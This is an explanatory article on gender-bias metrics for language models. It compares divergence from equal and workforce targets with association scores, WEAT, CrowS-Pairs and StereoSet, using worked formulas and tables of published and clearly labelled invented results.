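Their result for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama fits this explanation. The model's divergence from the equal target is 0.0008, equivalent to a split of about 53-47, and they conclude that it has no bias by that standard. Jiang and colleagues counted the genders in the same model's responses and found an average deviation of 36 percentage points from an even split for US occupations. The two studies used different occupations and tasks, so dilution may not explain the whole difference between the results. Still, a divergence near zero is weak evidence that an autoregressive model treats men and women alike.

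### What the prior does to the shares

For masked language models, the shares from formula 2 are relative to the prior, which is how strongly the model favors each gender before it is given the profession. They are therefore not percentages of people, although they look like them. The calculations below apply the formulas to invented probabilities, not to results from Shrestha and Srinivasan.

Suppose the priors are 0.40 for "he" and 0.20 for "she", as in the nurse example, and another profession leaves both probabilities unchanged. Both ratios are then 1, so the predicted gender distribution is 50-50 and its divergence from the equal target is zero. Yet the model still assigns "he" twice the probability of "she" at the blank. Without the correction, the split would be 67-33 and the divergence would be 0.029.

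A model whose predictions don't depend on the profession gets a 50-50 distribution for every profession, however strong its starting preference. For example, a model that gives "he" a hundred times the probability of "she" for every profession, and also when the profession is hidden, counts as the always-even model, even though it almost never produces "she".

A compact way to put this is in terms of the male-to-female ratio. With one word for each gender:

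ratio in the predicted distribution = ratio at the blank / ratio of the priors

For the nurse, this is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, which corresponds to 9% men. The uncorrected probabilities would have given 17%.

This makes reasonable sense with the equal target, where the question is whether the profession pushes the model towards one gender, and a share of 50% means that it does not. The workforce target is more problematic because a workforce percentage is an absolute figure. If 12% of nurses are men, that figure needs no correction for how many men work in other jobs.

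Consider a model that matches the workforce perfectly at the blank. For a profession with 12% men, "he" has 12% of the two pronouns' combined probability, and so on for every other profession. If its priors still favour "he" by two to one, the method produces the following:

| Men in the workforce | Share of "he" at the blank | Male share after the correction | Divergence from the workforce target |
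|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 6% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 0.029 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.013 |

The model gets a bias score above zero even though its pronouns are exactly right. To score zero for the balanced profession, it would have to give "he" twice the probability of "she".

### Can such a share be compared with a workforce percentage?

The predicted share can arguably be read as the proportion of nurses in a text who would be men if the text mentioned men and women equally often. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of a word's probability to its prior also shows how much more or less likely the profession is in a sentence about that word than in general. A ratio of 0.30 for "he" means that "nurse" is 0.30 times as likely in a sentence about "he" as in general, and a ratio of 3 for "she" means that it is three times as likely.

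In a labour force with as many men as women, that proportion is directly comparable with the percentage of nurses who are men. The US labour force is fairly close to an even split. Text may mention men more often than women for reasons unrelated to employment. The workforce statistics contain no such imbalance, so on this interpretation it is an advantage that the correction removes it from the model's side of the comparison.

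But the argument depends on two further conditions. One is that the model's probabilities satisfy Bayes' theorem. A masked language model makes a separate prediction for each version of the sentence, and its training does not guarantee that these predictions are consistent with each other.

The other condition is that the second blank stands for a profession. If the template leaves it open to other words, the correction removes the wrong amount. Results from Kurita and colleagues suggest that this is a problem in practice. They used the bare frame "he is" or "she is" followed by a word, and applied the same correction to several lists. BERT associated "he" more strongly than "she" with 80% of 234 positive character traits, 79% of 292 negative ones, and 88.5% of job titles from the 1,000 best-paid records in a Maryland county's salary data. Stereotypes might well explain why the high-paying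 jobs lean male, but they less easily explain why both good and bad traits do. A more likely reason is that the prior in this frame is a poor neutral point for such words, which would shift nearly all of them in the same direction.

Shrestha and Srinivasan's test templates, such as "started a career as", mostly limit the second blank to jobs, which makes the comparison with the workforce more defensible. The comparison is still approximate, and a small divergence from the workforce target does not show that the model would use "he" and "she" in the right proportions. A researcher can check those proportions directly by calculating the uncorrected shares, without running the model again.

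## Should the target be 50-50 or the real workforce?

Computing the divergence requires a target distribution, so anyone who uses the measure has to decide what an unbiased model would predict. Many bias tests don't specify this. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) divides fairness tests for language models into descriptive, normative and correlation tests. A descriptive test has a factual answer, such as which religious groups can argue for asylum in the United States. A normative test concerns what ought to happen, such as who should get a loan. A correlation test compares associations, such as the jobs a model names after "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", without specifying whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks reviewed in the paper were correlation tests.

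A template with a blank is also a correlation test. Nothing in "[MASK] is a nurse" indicates whether the model should predict the nurse's likely gender or treat both genders alike. A chatbot can be told which to do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent models 697 scenarios, each with two candidates who had identical qualifications but differed in traits such as race, gender or age. It asked each model who was likely to be selected and, separately, who should be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally much more often when asked who should be selected, with an average difference of 0.55 between the two rates. For GPT-5.5 the average difference was between -0.14 and 0.02, depending on the instruction, so it either hardly distinguished the two questions or treated candidates equally more often when predicting. BERT does not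 follow instructions, so the researcher has to make the distinction by choosing a target.

### The case for an equal target

Demographic parity is the principle that a system's outcomes should not depend on a person's group. In hiring, it requires that the same percentage of male and female applicants receive an offer. Shrestha and Srinivasan name it as one of the fairness principles behind the equal target. When a model fills in a blank in a sentence, it means that the male share of predictions should be the same for nurses, plumbers and judges.

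Strictly speaking, the principle requires only that the share is constant, and a model that predicted 70% men for every profession would satisfy it. The 50% comes from the correction for the prior, after which an even split means that the profession has made no difference. (Shrestha and Srinivasan also mention equalized odds and equal opportunity. Those principles compare how often a system is right about each group, which requires a correct answer for every case, and "[MASK] is a nurse" has none.)

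The main moral argument for the equal target is that the make-up of a profession is no reason to treat an individual differently, a point Bartl and colleagues make about hiring. Bhargava and colleagues adopt equal treatment as their standard for who should be selected, because their candidates differ in nothing besides gender that could justify a preference. They note that US discrimination law takes a similar approach, but acknowledge that the standard is contested. Some supporters of affirmative action would favour the candidate from the disadvantaged group when qualifications are equal, and for them an even split might not go far enough.

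The equal target also has practical advantages. It needs no employment data, and it is the same in every country and every year.

### The case for a workforce target

With a workforce target, a model is biased when its gender associations for a job differ from the actual proportions of men and women who do it. Shrestha and Srinivasan write that computer scientists usually count any difference between male and female associations as bias, even if the model matches reality, while psychologists consider such a match accurate.

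They also expect such a match to reduce misleading output and help with fact-checking. This seems plausible for a system that answers questions about the labour market, but they do not test whether retraining towards the workforce target reduces false statements. They report that performance on five benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, stayed about the same for two Llama models.

Their example of health advice shows that equality is sometimes the wrong goal, but not that employment figures are the right one.

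A better argument for the workforce target is that it can detect exaggeration. Suppose 70% of the people in a profession are men and a model predicts 95%. Comparing the model with a 50-50 target shows that it favors men, but only comparing it with the workforce shows that it overstates their share.

Some researchers use both standards. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, compares model outputs with the US workforce and with an even split, and describes both as distributions "that can be considered fair".

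### Normative and descriptive scores

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) had already scored masked language models against both standards in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*. They argued that most work on bias took a normative view, in which equality is the ideal. They wanted to add a descriptive view, which compares a model with society as official statistics record it.

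The percentages of men and women in each occupation come from the national statistics agencies of four countries. The lists contain 235 occupations from France, 2,415 from Norway, 3,325 from the United Kingdom and 314 from the United States. The probe sentences combine these occupations with 28 gendered words, such as "she", "the uncle" and "the ladies", and six phrases for having a job, in the past, present and future tenses. The US list alone produced 48,984 sentences.

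They tested four English, four Norwegian and two French models. For each sentence, they masked the gendered word and recorded the probability the model assigned to it, then averaged the probabilities to get a male and a female percentage for each occupation. They did not divide the probabilities by a prior.

They then sorted the occupations into three brackets. An occupation is female-dominated if women make up more than 55%, male-dominated if men do, and balanced if both are between 45% and 55%. The two scores are percentages of occupations:

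- The normative score is the percentage that the model places in the balanced bracket.
- The descriptive score is the percentage that the model places in the same bracket as the official statistics.

Touileb and colleagues call both measures bias scores, but a higher score means closer agreement with the standard. A model cannot reach 100% on both, because one that matched the workforce perfectly would put many occupations outside the balanced bracket.

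The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns show how much of the descriptive score comes from each group of occupations.

| Model (country of the statistics) | Normative | Descriptive | From female-dominated | From male-dominated | From balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (US) | 17.25 | 43.29 | 39.93 | 0.95 | 2.39 |
| BERT-large (US) | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 7.02 | 1.75 |
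| RoBERTa-base (US) | 0.15 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa-large (US) | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NorBERT (Norway) | 16.23 | 39.31 | 22.34 | 15.50 | 1.46 |
| NorBERT2 (Norway) | 3.17 | 34.67 | 33.57 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| NB-BERT-base (Norway) | 18.55 | 36.50 | 23.68 | 11.35 | 1.46 |
| NB-BERT-large (Norway) | 11.35 | 40.90 | 33.82 | 6.95 | 0.12 |
| CamemBERT (France) | 10.46 | 34.10 | 0.00 | 34.10 | 0.00 |
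| BARThez (France) | 6.45 | 37.08 | 0.00 | 37.08 | 0.00 |

Both versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, agree with the official US statistics for 42.81% of occupations, and only BERT does better. All of that agreement comes from female-dominated occupations. Neither version placed any male-dominated or balanced occupation correctly. This means that they put practically every occupation in the female bracket, and that 42.81% is the percentage of female-dominated occupations on the list.

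A rule that ignored the occupation and always answered "mostly women" would therefore also score 42.81%. BERT-base beats that rule by only half a percentage point, and BERT-large beats it by six. On the UK data the same rule would score 34.56%, compared with 35.33% for BERT-base and 40.43% for BERT-large. The descriptive score needs to be compared with this kind of baseline, just as the divergence needs to be compared with the always-even model.

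If RoBERTa favours female words by about the same factor for every occupation, dividing by the prior would bring its shares close to 50-50 and move its normative score from nearly the worst possible to nearly the best. The choice of words probably isn't the main cause of this preference. The English list has 15 female and 13 male words, so if all of them were equally probable, even a simple sum would be only 54% female, which is still balanced.

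The brackets also don't measure how far off a prediction is. Suppose women make up 56% of an occupation. A prediction of 99% women counts as correct, because both figures are in the female bracket, while a prediction of 54% counts as wrong. Shrestha and Srinivasan's divergence would be 0.673 for the first prediction and 0.0004 for the second. Their measure is therefore an improvement on the brackets, although a percentage of correct answers is easier to understand.

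No model gets more than 2.4 percentage points of its descriptive score from balanced occupations. Predictions can easily miss the balanced bracket because it is only 10 points wide, while the other two are 45 points each. Errors on balanced occupations are still especially informative because the equal and workforce targets nearly coincide there, so a model that predicts a large majority of one gender is biased by either standard.

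The same three researchers had found a similar weakness in *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (2022). They compared four Norwegian and two multilingual models with official figures for 418 occupations in Norway. The larger Norwegian models were good at recognising occupations in which one gender clearly dominates. But none of the six came close to the real distribution for balanced occupations such as diplomat, doctor and judge, and they mostly treated balanced occupations as male.

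### Do workforce figures deserve to be a standard?

Workforce figures partly reflect past discrimination. If employers kept women out of engineering for decades, a model that matches today's figures reproduces the effects of that exclusion. Shrestha and Srinivasan acknowledge that matching real-world data can introduce or preserve social biases, and they want researchers to justify the workforce target case by case.

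One reply is that researchers can compare a model with the workforce without recommending that the model match it. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compare a model with US labour statistics but say they do not think models should match them. In their Norwegian study, Touileb and colleagues do not think a model that reflects the female majority in nursing is necessarily harmful, as long as no system uses it to reject male applicants.

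This reply works better for measurement than for retraining. A model retrained to match the workforce reproduces the current gender distribution wherever people use it, so the developer is doing more than describing that distribution. Shrestha and Srinivasan use the workforce target for both purposes, so the objection applies to part of their work.

### Which workforce?

The workforce target also depends on the country. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria said who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. American respondents strongly associated secretaries and hairdressers with women, while Indian respondents associated secretaries with men and were close to neutral on hairdressers. A model trained on English text from all over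 the world has no obvious national workforce to match.

Switching to another country's workforce data can change a model's score even if its predictions barely change. BERT-base's descriptive score is eight percentage points higher on the US data than on the UK data. The score of a rule that always answers "mostly women" rises by about as much, so the gap probably comes from the lists of occupations and not from anything the model learned about the US.

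The workforce data can also be newer than the model's training text. Shrestha and Srinivasan compare BERT, which dates from 2018 and was trained partly on older books, with the US workforce of 2024. Part of the divergence could therefore come from changes in employment since the text was written.

Even for one country and year, the share of women in a profession depends on how statisticians group jobs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, puts the share for cleaners at 46%. This is a weighted average of two US categories: janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). A model that predicted 89% women for "cleaner" might misrepresent the workforce, or it might reflect a narrower sense of the word that covers only maids and housekeeping cleaners.

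Official statistics can also miss workers. When Kazemi and colleagues compared their Indian survey with the government's labour force survey, the correlation was 0.42 across 12 occupations, but 0.89 for five occupations in the formal sector, such as doctor and teacher. They attribute the difference to official surveys undercounting women in informal work. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), which compares the language model GPT-2 with US figures, notes that these figures leave out women's domestic work and lack data on some informal jobs.

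Researchers can reduce these problems by matching the statistics to the place where people will use the system. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French, where the translator usually has to choose one. The models' choices correlated only moderately with employment figures from the Basque Country, at 0.49 or less, and all the models used masculine forms too often. They often made housekeepers masculine, although 96.5% of housekeepers in the regional data are women. Local statistics make sense for a Basque translation system, but less sense for a general-purpose model with users everywhere.

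### Training text and public opinion as alternatives

A model learns from text, not employment records, so another possible target is the gender proportions in its training text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) makes this comparison for OLMo, whose training data is public. Before instruction tuning, the model's gender proportions for occupations closely matched those in the text, although the model underrepresented women even more than the text did.

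Gadhia and colleagues studied a later version, OLMo 3, and found that the gender balance differed between its training text, the workforce and the model's output. They asked the model, without specifying a gender, to write stories about people in 15 occupations. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the share of characters who were women was higher than the share of women in the workforce. Each later stage of training increased this tendency, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those for the original model. Yet in the instruction data from the first of these stages, most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

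People's beliefs about the gender of occupations are another possible standard. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models' choices followed these beliefs more closely than they followed US labour statistics.

Comparing a model's gender associations with its training text shows whether the model copies or amplifies a pattern, and comparing them with people's beliefs shows whether it has learned a stereotype. Neither the text nor the beliefs make a convincing target, because a model that perfectly reproduced sexist text or a widespread prejudice would have a divergence of zero.

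### Only two genders

The official statistics in these studies count only men and women. Shrestha and Srinivasan, Touileb and colleagues, and Gadhia and colleagues all give this as their reason for treating gender as binary. In the Norwegian study, Touileb and colleagues left out the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" because it had no counterpart in the statistics and few Norwegians use it.

Including non-binary people is difficult for reasons beyond limited data. A non-binary share could be added to the equal target, because the divergence formula works with three or more categories and the equal target needs no statistics. But an even split would then set the non-binary share at a third in every profession, far more than in any population. Demographic parity would still make sense, because it requires only that the share be the same for every profession. However, it does not determine what that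 share should be, and the equal target would lose much of its simplicity.

### Can an equal target erase true information?

Wang and colleagues criticise the assumption that a fair model must treat all groups identically. Of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, 32 were based on it, and a model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score on them. In their examples of what can go wrong, Claude answered falsely that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. They also argue that a model must have learned about stereotypes to recognise them.

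Similarly, a model trained towards 50-50 for every profession might become worse at answering questions about the actual gender makeup of professions. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire on questions where group differences matter.

However, a model could give "he" and "she" equal probability in "[MASK] is a nurse" and still correctly complete a sentence about the percentage of women in nursing. Shrestha and Srinivasan check whether their retrained models still process language well, but not whether they retain such facts. Losing these facts is therefore a real risk of retraining, but it is unknown how often this happens with their method. The objection matters less if the equal target is used only for measurement, because measuring a model doesn't change it.

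### The same choice in generated text

Jiang and colleagues tested and retrained four autoregressive models on 39 British and American occupations, using each of the two targets. They measured bias by counting the men and women in the models' responses. Before retraining, all but the smallest Llama model were closer to the workforce than to an even split, but they tended to exaggerate the workforce's imbalances. In the United States, 21% of software developers are women, but in one comparison only 8% of the developers in a model's responses were women before retraining.

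The table shows the average deviation from each target for US occupations, in percentage points:

| Method | Qwen 7B, workforce | Qwen 7B, equal | Llama 8B, workforce | Llama 8B, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 30.6 | 13.1 | 35.6 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 23.1 | 40.9 | 22.9 | 23.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.7 | 5.1 | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| Direct preference optimization | 17.7 | 50.0 | 14.7 | 50.0 |
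| Jiang and colleagues' method | 8.6 | 6.1 | 10.8 | 9.1 |

Stating the target in the prompt made three of the four results worse. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model to prefer one response over another, missed the equal target by 50 points, which means that every response about a given occupation had the same gender. Jiang and colleagues explain that the technique pushes a model towards a single best answer, but the task requires a mixture.

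The paper's method makes the model produce a special token for "male" or "female" before each answer. One part of the training matches the probabilities of these tokens to the target, and another teaches the model to write an answer that fits the token. The method worked best for the workforce target, while ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on the equal target in these two models. A likely reason is that the equal target is the same for every occupation, while the workforce target varies.

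The target a model is closer to can also depend on whether one measures its answers or its word probabilities. The untrained Qwen 7B's answers about British occupations were closer to the workforce, deviating from it by 13 points and from an even split by 31. When Jiang and colleagues instead measured the probabilities of "male" and "female" before the model chose a word, it was closer to an even split, deviating from it by 11 points and from the workforce by 25.

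When the models wrote longer texts, in this case stories about a day in a worker's life, the new method did little to bring the gender split closer to either target. For Llama 8B and US occupations, the deviation from the real workforce rose from 23 to 25 points, and the deviation from an even split fell from 38 to 37.

Kazemi and colleagues used instructions instead of training to steer models that generated film scenes, podcasts and other media. When asked for balanced representation, seven of eight models overrepresented women. Asking the models to match the country's actual demographics brought no reliable improvement. Kazemi and colleagues consider the choice of target a value judgement for policymakers, the affected communities and the organisations that deploy a model. Matching local opinion may reinforce patterns that a community is trying to change, but an even split imposes the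 developers' values on that community.

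## How does divergence from a target differ from association scores?

Most measures of gender bias in language models compare how strongly a model associates a word such as "nurse" with each gender. They treat equal association as the ideal, so the researcher does not have to choose a target distribution. The score difference is one such measure. For a single profession, one template and one pair of gendered words, the divergence from an equal target is a function of the score difference. The two measures can lead to different conclusions only when the researcher combines several professions or several gendered words, or uses a workforce target.

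### Similarity between embeddings

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, works on embeddings instead of probabilities. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017. They modelled it on the implicit association test, in which psychologists measure people's reaction times to stereotypical and counter-stereotypical pairings. A test of gender and careers needs four lists: male words, female words, career words and family words. The calculation has four steps:

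1. Find the cosine similarity between each career or family word and each gendered word. This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
2. For each career or family word, subtract its average similarity to the female words from its average similarity to the male words. The result is the word's lean.
3. Subtract the average lean of the family words from the average lean of the career words.
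4. Divide by the standard deviation of the leans of all the career and family words.

The final number, called the effect size, lies between -2 and 2 for lists of equal length. A program tests for significance by shuffling the words between two of the lists many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a larger difference than the real lists do.

BERT has no fixed embedding for a word, so an association test has to put the words in sentences. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted WEAT into the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put each word into a simple sentence, such as "This is Katie", and compared the embeddings of whole sentences. In the test of male and female names with career and family words, an older model with one embedding per word had an effect size of 1.74, while the larger version of BERT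 had 0.08, which was not significant.

May and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT is less biased. Some of its results were inconsistent. A test contrasting mathematics with the arts and one contrasting science with the arts should give similar results for gender, but BERT's p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. May and colleagues conclude that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and they suspect that cosine similarity is a poor measure for models like BERT.

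The effect size also has a weakness that is not specific to BERT. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) shows that it depends on how uniform the leans are within each list, not on how far apart the two lists are. If every career word leans male by 0.01 and every family word leans female by 0.01, the effect size is 2, the maximum. It would still be 2 if the leans were 0.5. If all the words lean male by exactly the same amount, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined.

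### WEAT against the score difference

Kurita and colleagues applied WEAT and their own score difference to the smaller BERT, using five of WEAT's original tests. They calculated an average score difference for each word and then an effect size in much the same way as in WEAT. An asterisk marks significance at p < 0.01:

| Test | WEAT on BERT | Score difference on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.67 | 0.87* |
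| European Americans and African Americans, pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male and female, career and family | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male and female, mathematics and arts | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Male and female, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96* |

WEAT found no significant effect in any of the five categories, while the score difference was significant in all of them. But the effect sizes are closer than you would expect from the significance results, and WEAT's is larger in the test of race.

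The word lists may partly explain the result. For WEAT, Kurita and colleagues had to drop words that were missing from BERT's vocabulary, and a test with few words rarely reaches significance. For the score difference, they used only a few common words, such as "he", "she" and "boys". They also shuffled different lists in the two significance tests. So the comparison is good evidence that the whole procedure is more sensitive than WEAT on BERT, but it does not isolate the formula's effect.

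Bartl and colleagues then used association scores for professions. These are their averages for the smaller English BERT, with the score difference calculated from them:

| Professions | Male words | Female words | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | +0.16 | -0.83 | +0.99 |
| Balanced | +0.05 | -0.35 | +0.40 |
| Female-dominated | -0.68 | +0.50 | -1.18 |

In the male-dominated and female-dominated groups, BERT leans the same way as the workforce. In the balanced group, where about half the workers are women, it leans male. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the default worker is culturally seen as a man unless women typically do the job.

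The separate columns contain information that the score difference loses. When a male-dominated or balanced profession becomes visible, the probabilities of the male words hardly change, and the lean toward male words comes mostly from the female words becoming less probable. An average score of -0.83 means that a female word typically falls to about 44% of its prior probability. A gender distribution loses this information too, because it would be the same if the female words had not changed and the male words had become more probable.

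### Paired sentences

Another family of tests uses sentences written by people. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid American crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One pair describes an important discovery that "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist" in one sentence and from a male one in the other. The 1,508 pairs cover nine kinds of bias, and 262 of them concern gender.

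To score a sentence, a program hides the words it shares with the other sentence in its pair, one at a time, and leaves the differing words visible. It then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the hidden words. The model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence gets the higher total, and the ideal is 50%. On the gender pairs, the smaller BERT scored 58.0%, and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 57.3% and 64.9%.

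Nangia and colleagues keep the differing words visible because some are more common than others. "John", for example, may appear more often in the training text than "Shaniqua". The prior in the score difference also corrects for word frequency. If a model's probabilities satisfied Bayes' theorem, both methods would measure the same quantity, though they condition in opposite directions.

CrowS-Pairs counts only which sentence the model prefers in each pair, not how strongly. A model that slightly prefers the stereotypical sentence in every pair scores 100%, while one that strongly prefers it in 60% of pairs and strongly prefers the other sentence in the rest scores 60%. Nangia and colleagues examined the strength of the preferences separately and found that the models with the worst scores also tended to have stronger preferences when they chose the stereotypical sentence.

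StereoSet adds a check on whether the model is any good at language. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021), in *StereoSet*, had crowdworkers write a context with three possible continuations. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (meaningless). The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, with an ideal of 50. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, with an ideal of 100. A third score combines them:

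combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 - stereotype score) / 50

A model that chooses at random has a perfect stereotype score of 50, but its language modelling score is only 50, so its combined score is 50 out of 100. Divergence from the equal target doesn't account for language ability, so a model that had learned nothing might get a perfect score. Shrestha and Srinivasan therefore have to test language ability separately after retraining.

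StereoSet's "profession" category mostly covers stereotypes about the people in a job, such as that they are nerdy, greedy or rude, so a high score there is not evidence of gender-profession bias.

The quality of both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet is in doubt. When Nangia and colleagues had new annotators check samples of each, the annotators accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet examples. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) cites later work that found problems with the data in both. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) praises the paired design of CrowS-Pairs for allowing fine-grained measurement but notes that short, isolated sentences capture little context. The stereotypes in both collections are also American.

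### From the score difference to the divergence

The link between the score difference and the divergence follows from the formulas for the predicted shares and the divergence. Take one template and one pair of gendered words, and let d be the score difference. The male ratio of probability to prior is then exp(d) times the female ratio, so

male share = 1 / (1 + exp(-d))

For the nurse in the earlier example, d is -2.30 and exp(2.30) is 10, so the male share is 1/11, or 9%.

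With the equal target, both target shares are 0.5, and the divergence simplifies to

D = -¼ × ln(4 × male share × female share)

Substituting the shares gives

D = ½ × ln cosh(d/2)

Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(x) = (exp(x) + exp(-x)) / 2. For the nurse, cosh(1.15) is 1.74, its logarithm is 0.553, and half of that is 0.277, the same divergence as before.

The hyperbolic cosine has the same value for d and -d, so the divergence loses the sign of d. It always increases with the size of d, so ranking professions by their divergence from the equal target gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the score difference. For a single profession, then, the divergence contains strictly less information than the score difference.

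The table gives some calculated values, with a workforce target of 12% men in the last column:

| Score difference | Male share | Divergence from the equal target | Divergence from the workforce target |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.30 | 91% | 0.277 | 0.877 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.163 |
| -1.00 | 27% | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| -1.99 | 12% | 0.215 | 0 |
| -2.30 | 9% | 0.277 | 0.002 |
| -4.00 | 2% | 0.663 | 0.066 |

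The two measures also scale differently. For a small score difference d, the divergence from the equal target is about d²/16, so halving d cuts the divergence by three quarters. A percentage reduction in divergence in one paper is therefore not directly comparable to a percentage reduction in score difference in another.

Shrestha and Srinivasan compare their retraining method with that of Bartl and colleagues, who trained BERT further on text in which a program had swapped the genders. They report that their method removes more than 98% of the bias in every group of professions, while that of Bartl and colleagues removes more than 90%, 58% and 68% in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced professions, respectively. They acknowledge that the metrics differ but find the comparison insightful.

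The percentages for Bartl and colleagues are reductions in the score difference. If we convert the group averages before and after retraining into divergences, the reductions become about 99%, 81% and 89%. This is an approximation because it uses averages instead of individual professions, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent gap comes from the change of scale.

### Averaging over professions

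Suppose a model has a score difference of +2.30 for plumbers and -2.30 for nurses. These differences average 0, the same as for a model with no bias, but the average divergence from the equal target is 0.277.

The same thing happens with real data. The three groups in the study by Bartl and colleagues are the same size, so the score difference averages +0.07 across all 60 professions, although each group's average is much further from zero. The three group averages correspond to divergences of 0.059, 0.010 and 0.082, with a mean of 0.050.

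This is an argument against averaging signed numbers, not against the score difference itself. Bartl and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the groups separately. Schröder and colleagues recommend averaging absolute values in their measure for embeddings. That also works here, where the average absolute score difference for the plumber and the nurse is 2.30.

With divergence, opposite gender preferences can also cancel out within a profession. Suppose that for "nurse" one template gives a ratio of 3 for "he" and 0.3 for "she", and another gives 0.3 for "he" and 3 for "she". The ratios for each pronoun sum to 3.3, so the predicted gender distribution is 50-50 and the divergence from the equal target is zero. The model counts as unbiased even though the pronoun it favors depends entirely on the template's wording.

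### Moving the ideal away from zero

The ideal score difference is always zero with the equal target. With a workforce target, it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of men to women in the profession, or -1.99 if 12% are men.

A score difference of zero can be a serious error. For example, Bartl and colleagues found that BERT associated dental hygienists very weakly with both male and female words, although 96% of the people in the job are women. If the predicted distribution were exactly 50-50, its divergence would be 0 from the equal target but 0.26 from the workforce target.

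More generally, Bartl and colleagues conclude that BERT's bias in the male-dominated and female-dominated groups corresponds to the real workforce. That is true of the direction. But to match the workforce in size, the score difference would have to be between +3.4 and +5.0 for their male-dominated professions and between -2.0 and -4.3 for their female-dominated ones. The actual averages of +0.99 and -1.18 fall well short. (The comparison is rough, both because the averages mix many words and sentences and because the prior may not be a neutral baseline.)

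In principle, subtracting the ideal score difference from the actual one would give the same information, but it would weight errors differently from the divergence. If a model's score difference is off by 1 for a balanced profession, the male share moves from 50% to 73% or 27%, and the divergence is 0.060. If the score difference is 1 too low for a profession that is 98% male, the male share only falls to 95%, and the divergence is 0.007. The score difference measures errors in odds, while the divergence is closer to measuring errors in the share of workers, although it still heavily penalises shares near zero.

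### Combining gendered words

The measures also differ in how they combine several words or templates. Researchers who use association scores usually average them. Shrestha and Srinivasan exponentiate the scores and add up the resulting ratios. Here is an invented example with two male and two female words:

| | Ratios to prior | Average association score | Sum of ratios | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
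| Male words | 0.3 and 5 | 0.20 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Female words | 3 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 40% |

The average scores are equal, so their difference is zero, but the predicted gender distribution is 60-40. The averages weigh increases and decreases equally, while the 5 dominates the sums.

The two methods can give opposite results about which gender the model favours. If we change the female ratio from 0.5 to 0.6, the average score difference becomes -0.09, a slight lean towards women, while the distribution is still 60% male.

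Neither way of combining the words is clearly right, but because the two differ, converting published average scores into a gender distribution, or the reverse, requires the results for individual words.

### Skew and stereotype

A model can lean towards one gender for all professions, or towards different genders for different professions. *Stereotype and Skew* (2021) calls the general lean "skew" and the difference between professions "stereotype". The paper measures both with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a model has to work out whether a pronoun refers to, for example, the physician or the secretary. Among models without further training, those with more skew tended to have less stereotype, so a model that scores well on one measure may score badly on the other.

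Schröder and colleagues define skew as the average of the biases of individual words and stereotype as the standard deviation of those biases. For professions, these are the average and standard deviation of the score difference.

The next table shows how four invented models score on several measures. Half of the professions are stereotypically male and half are stereotypically female. The effect size is the WEAT formula applied to score differences. The last column imitates CrowS-Pairs by counting the professions for which the model leans towards the stereotypical gender.

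| Model's prediction | Skew | Stereotype | Effect size | Divergence from the equal target | Stereotypical leans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% men for every profession | +0.85 | 0 | undefined | 0.044 | 50% |
| 70% for the stereotypical gender | 0 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.044 | 100% |
| 70% for the opposite gender | 0 | 0.85 | -2 | 0.044 | 0% |
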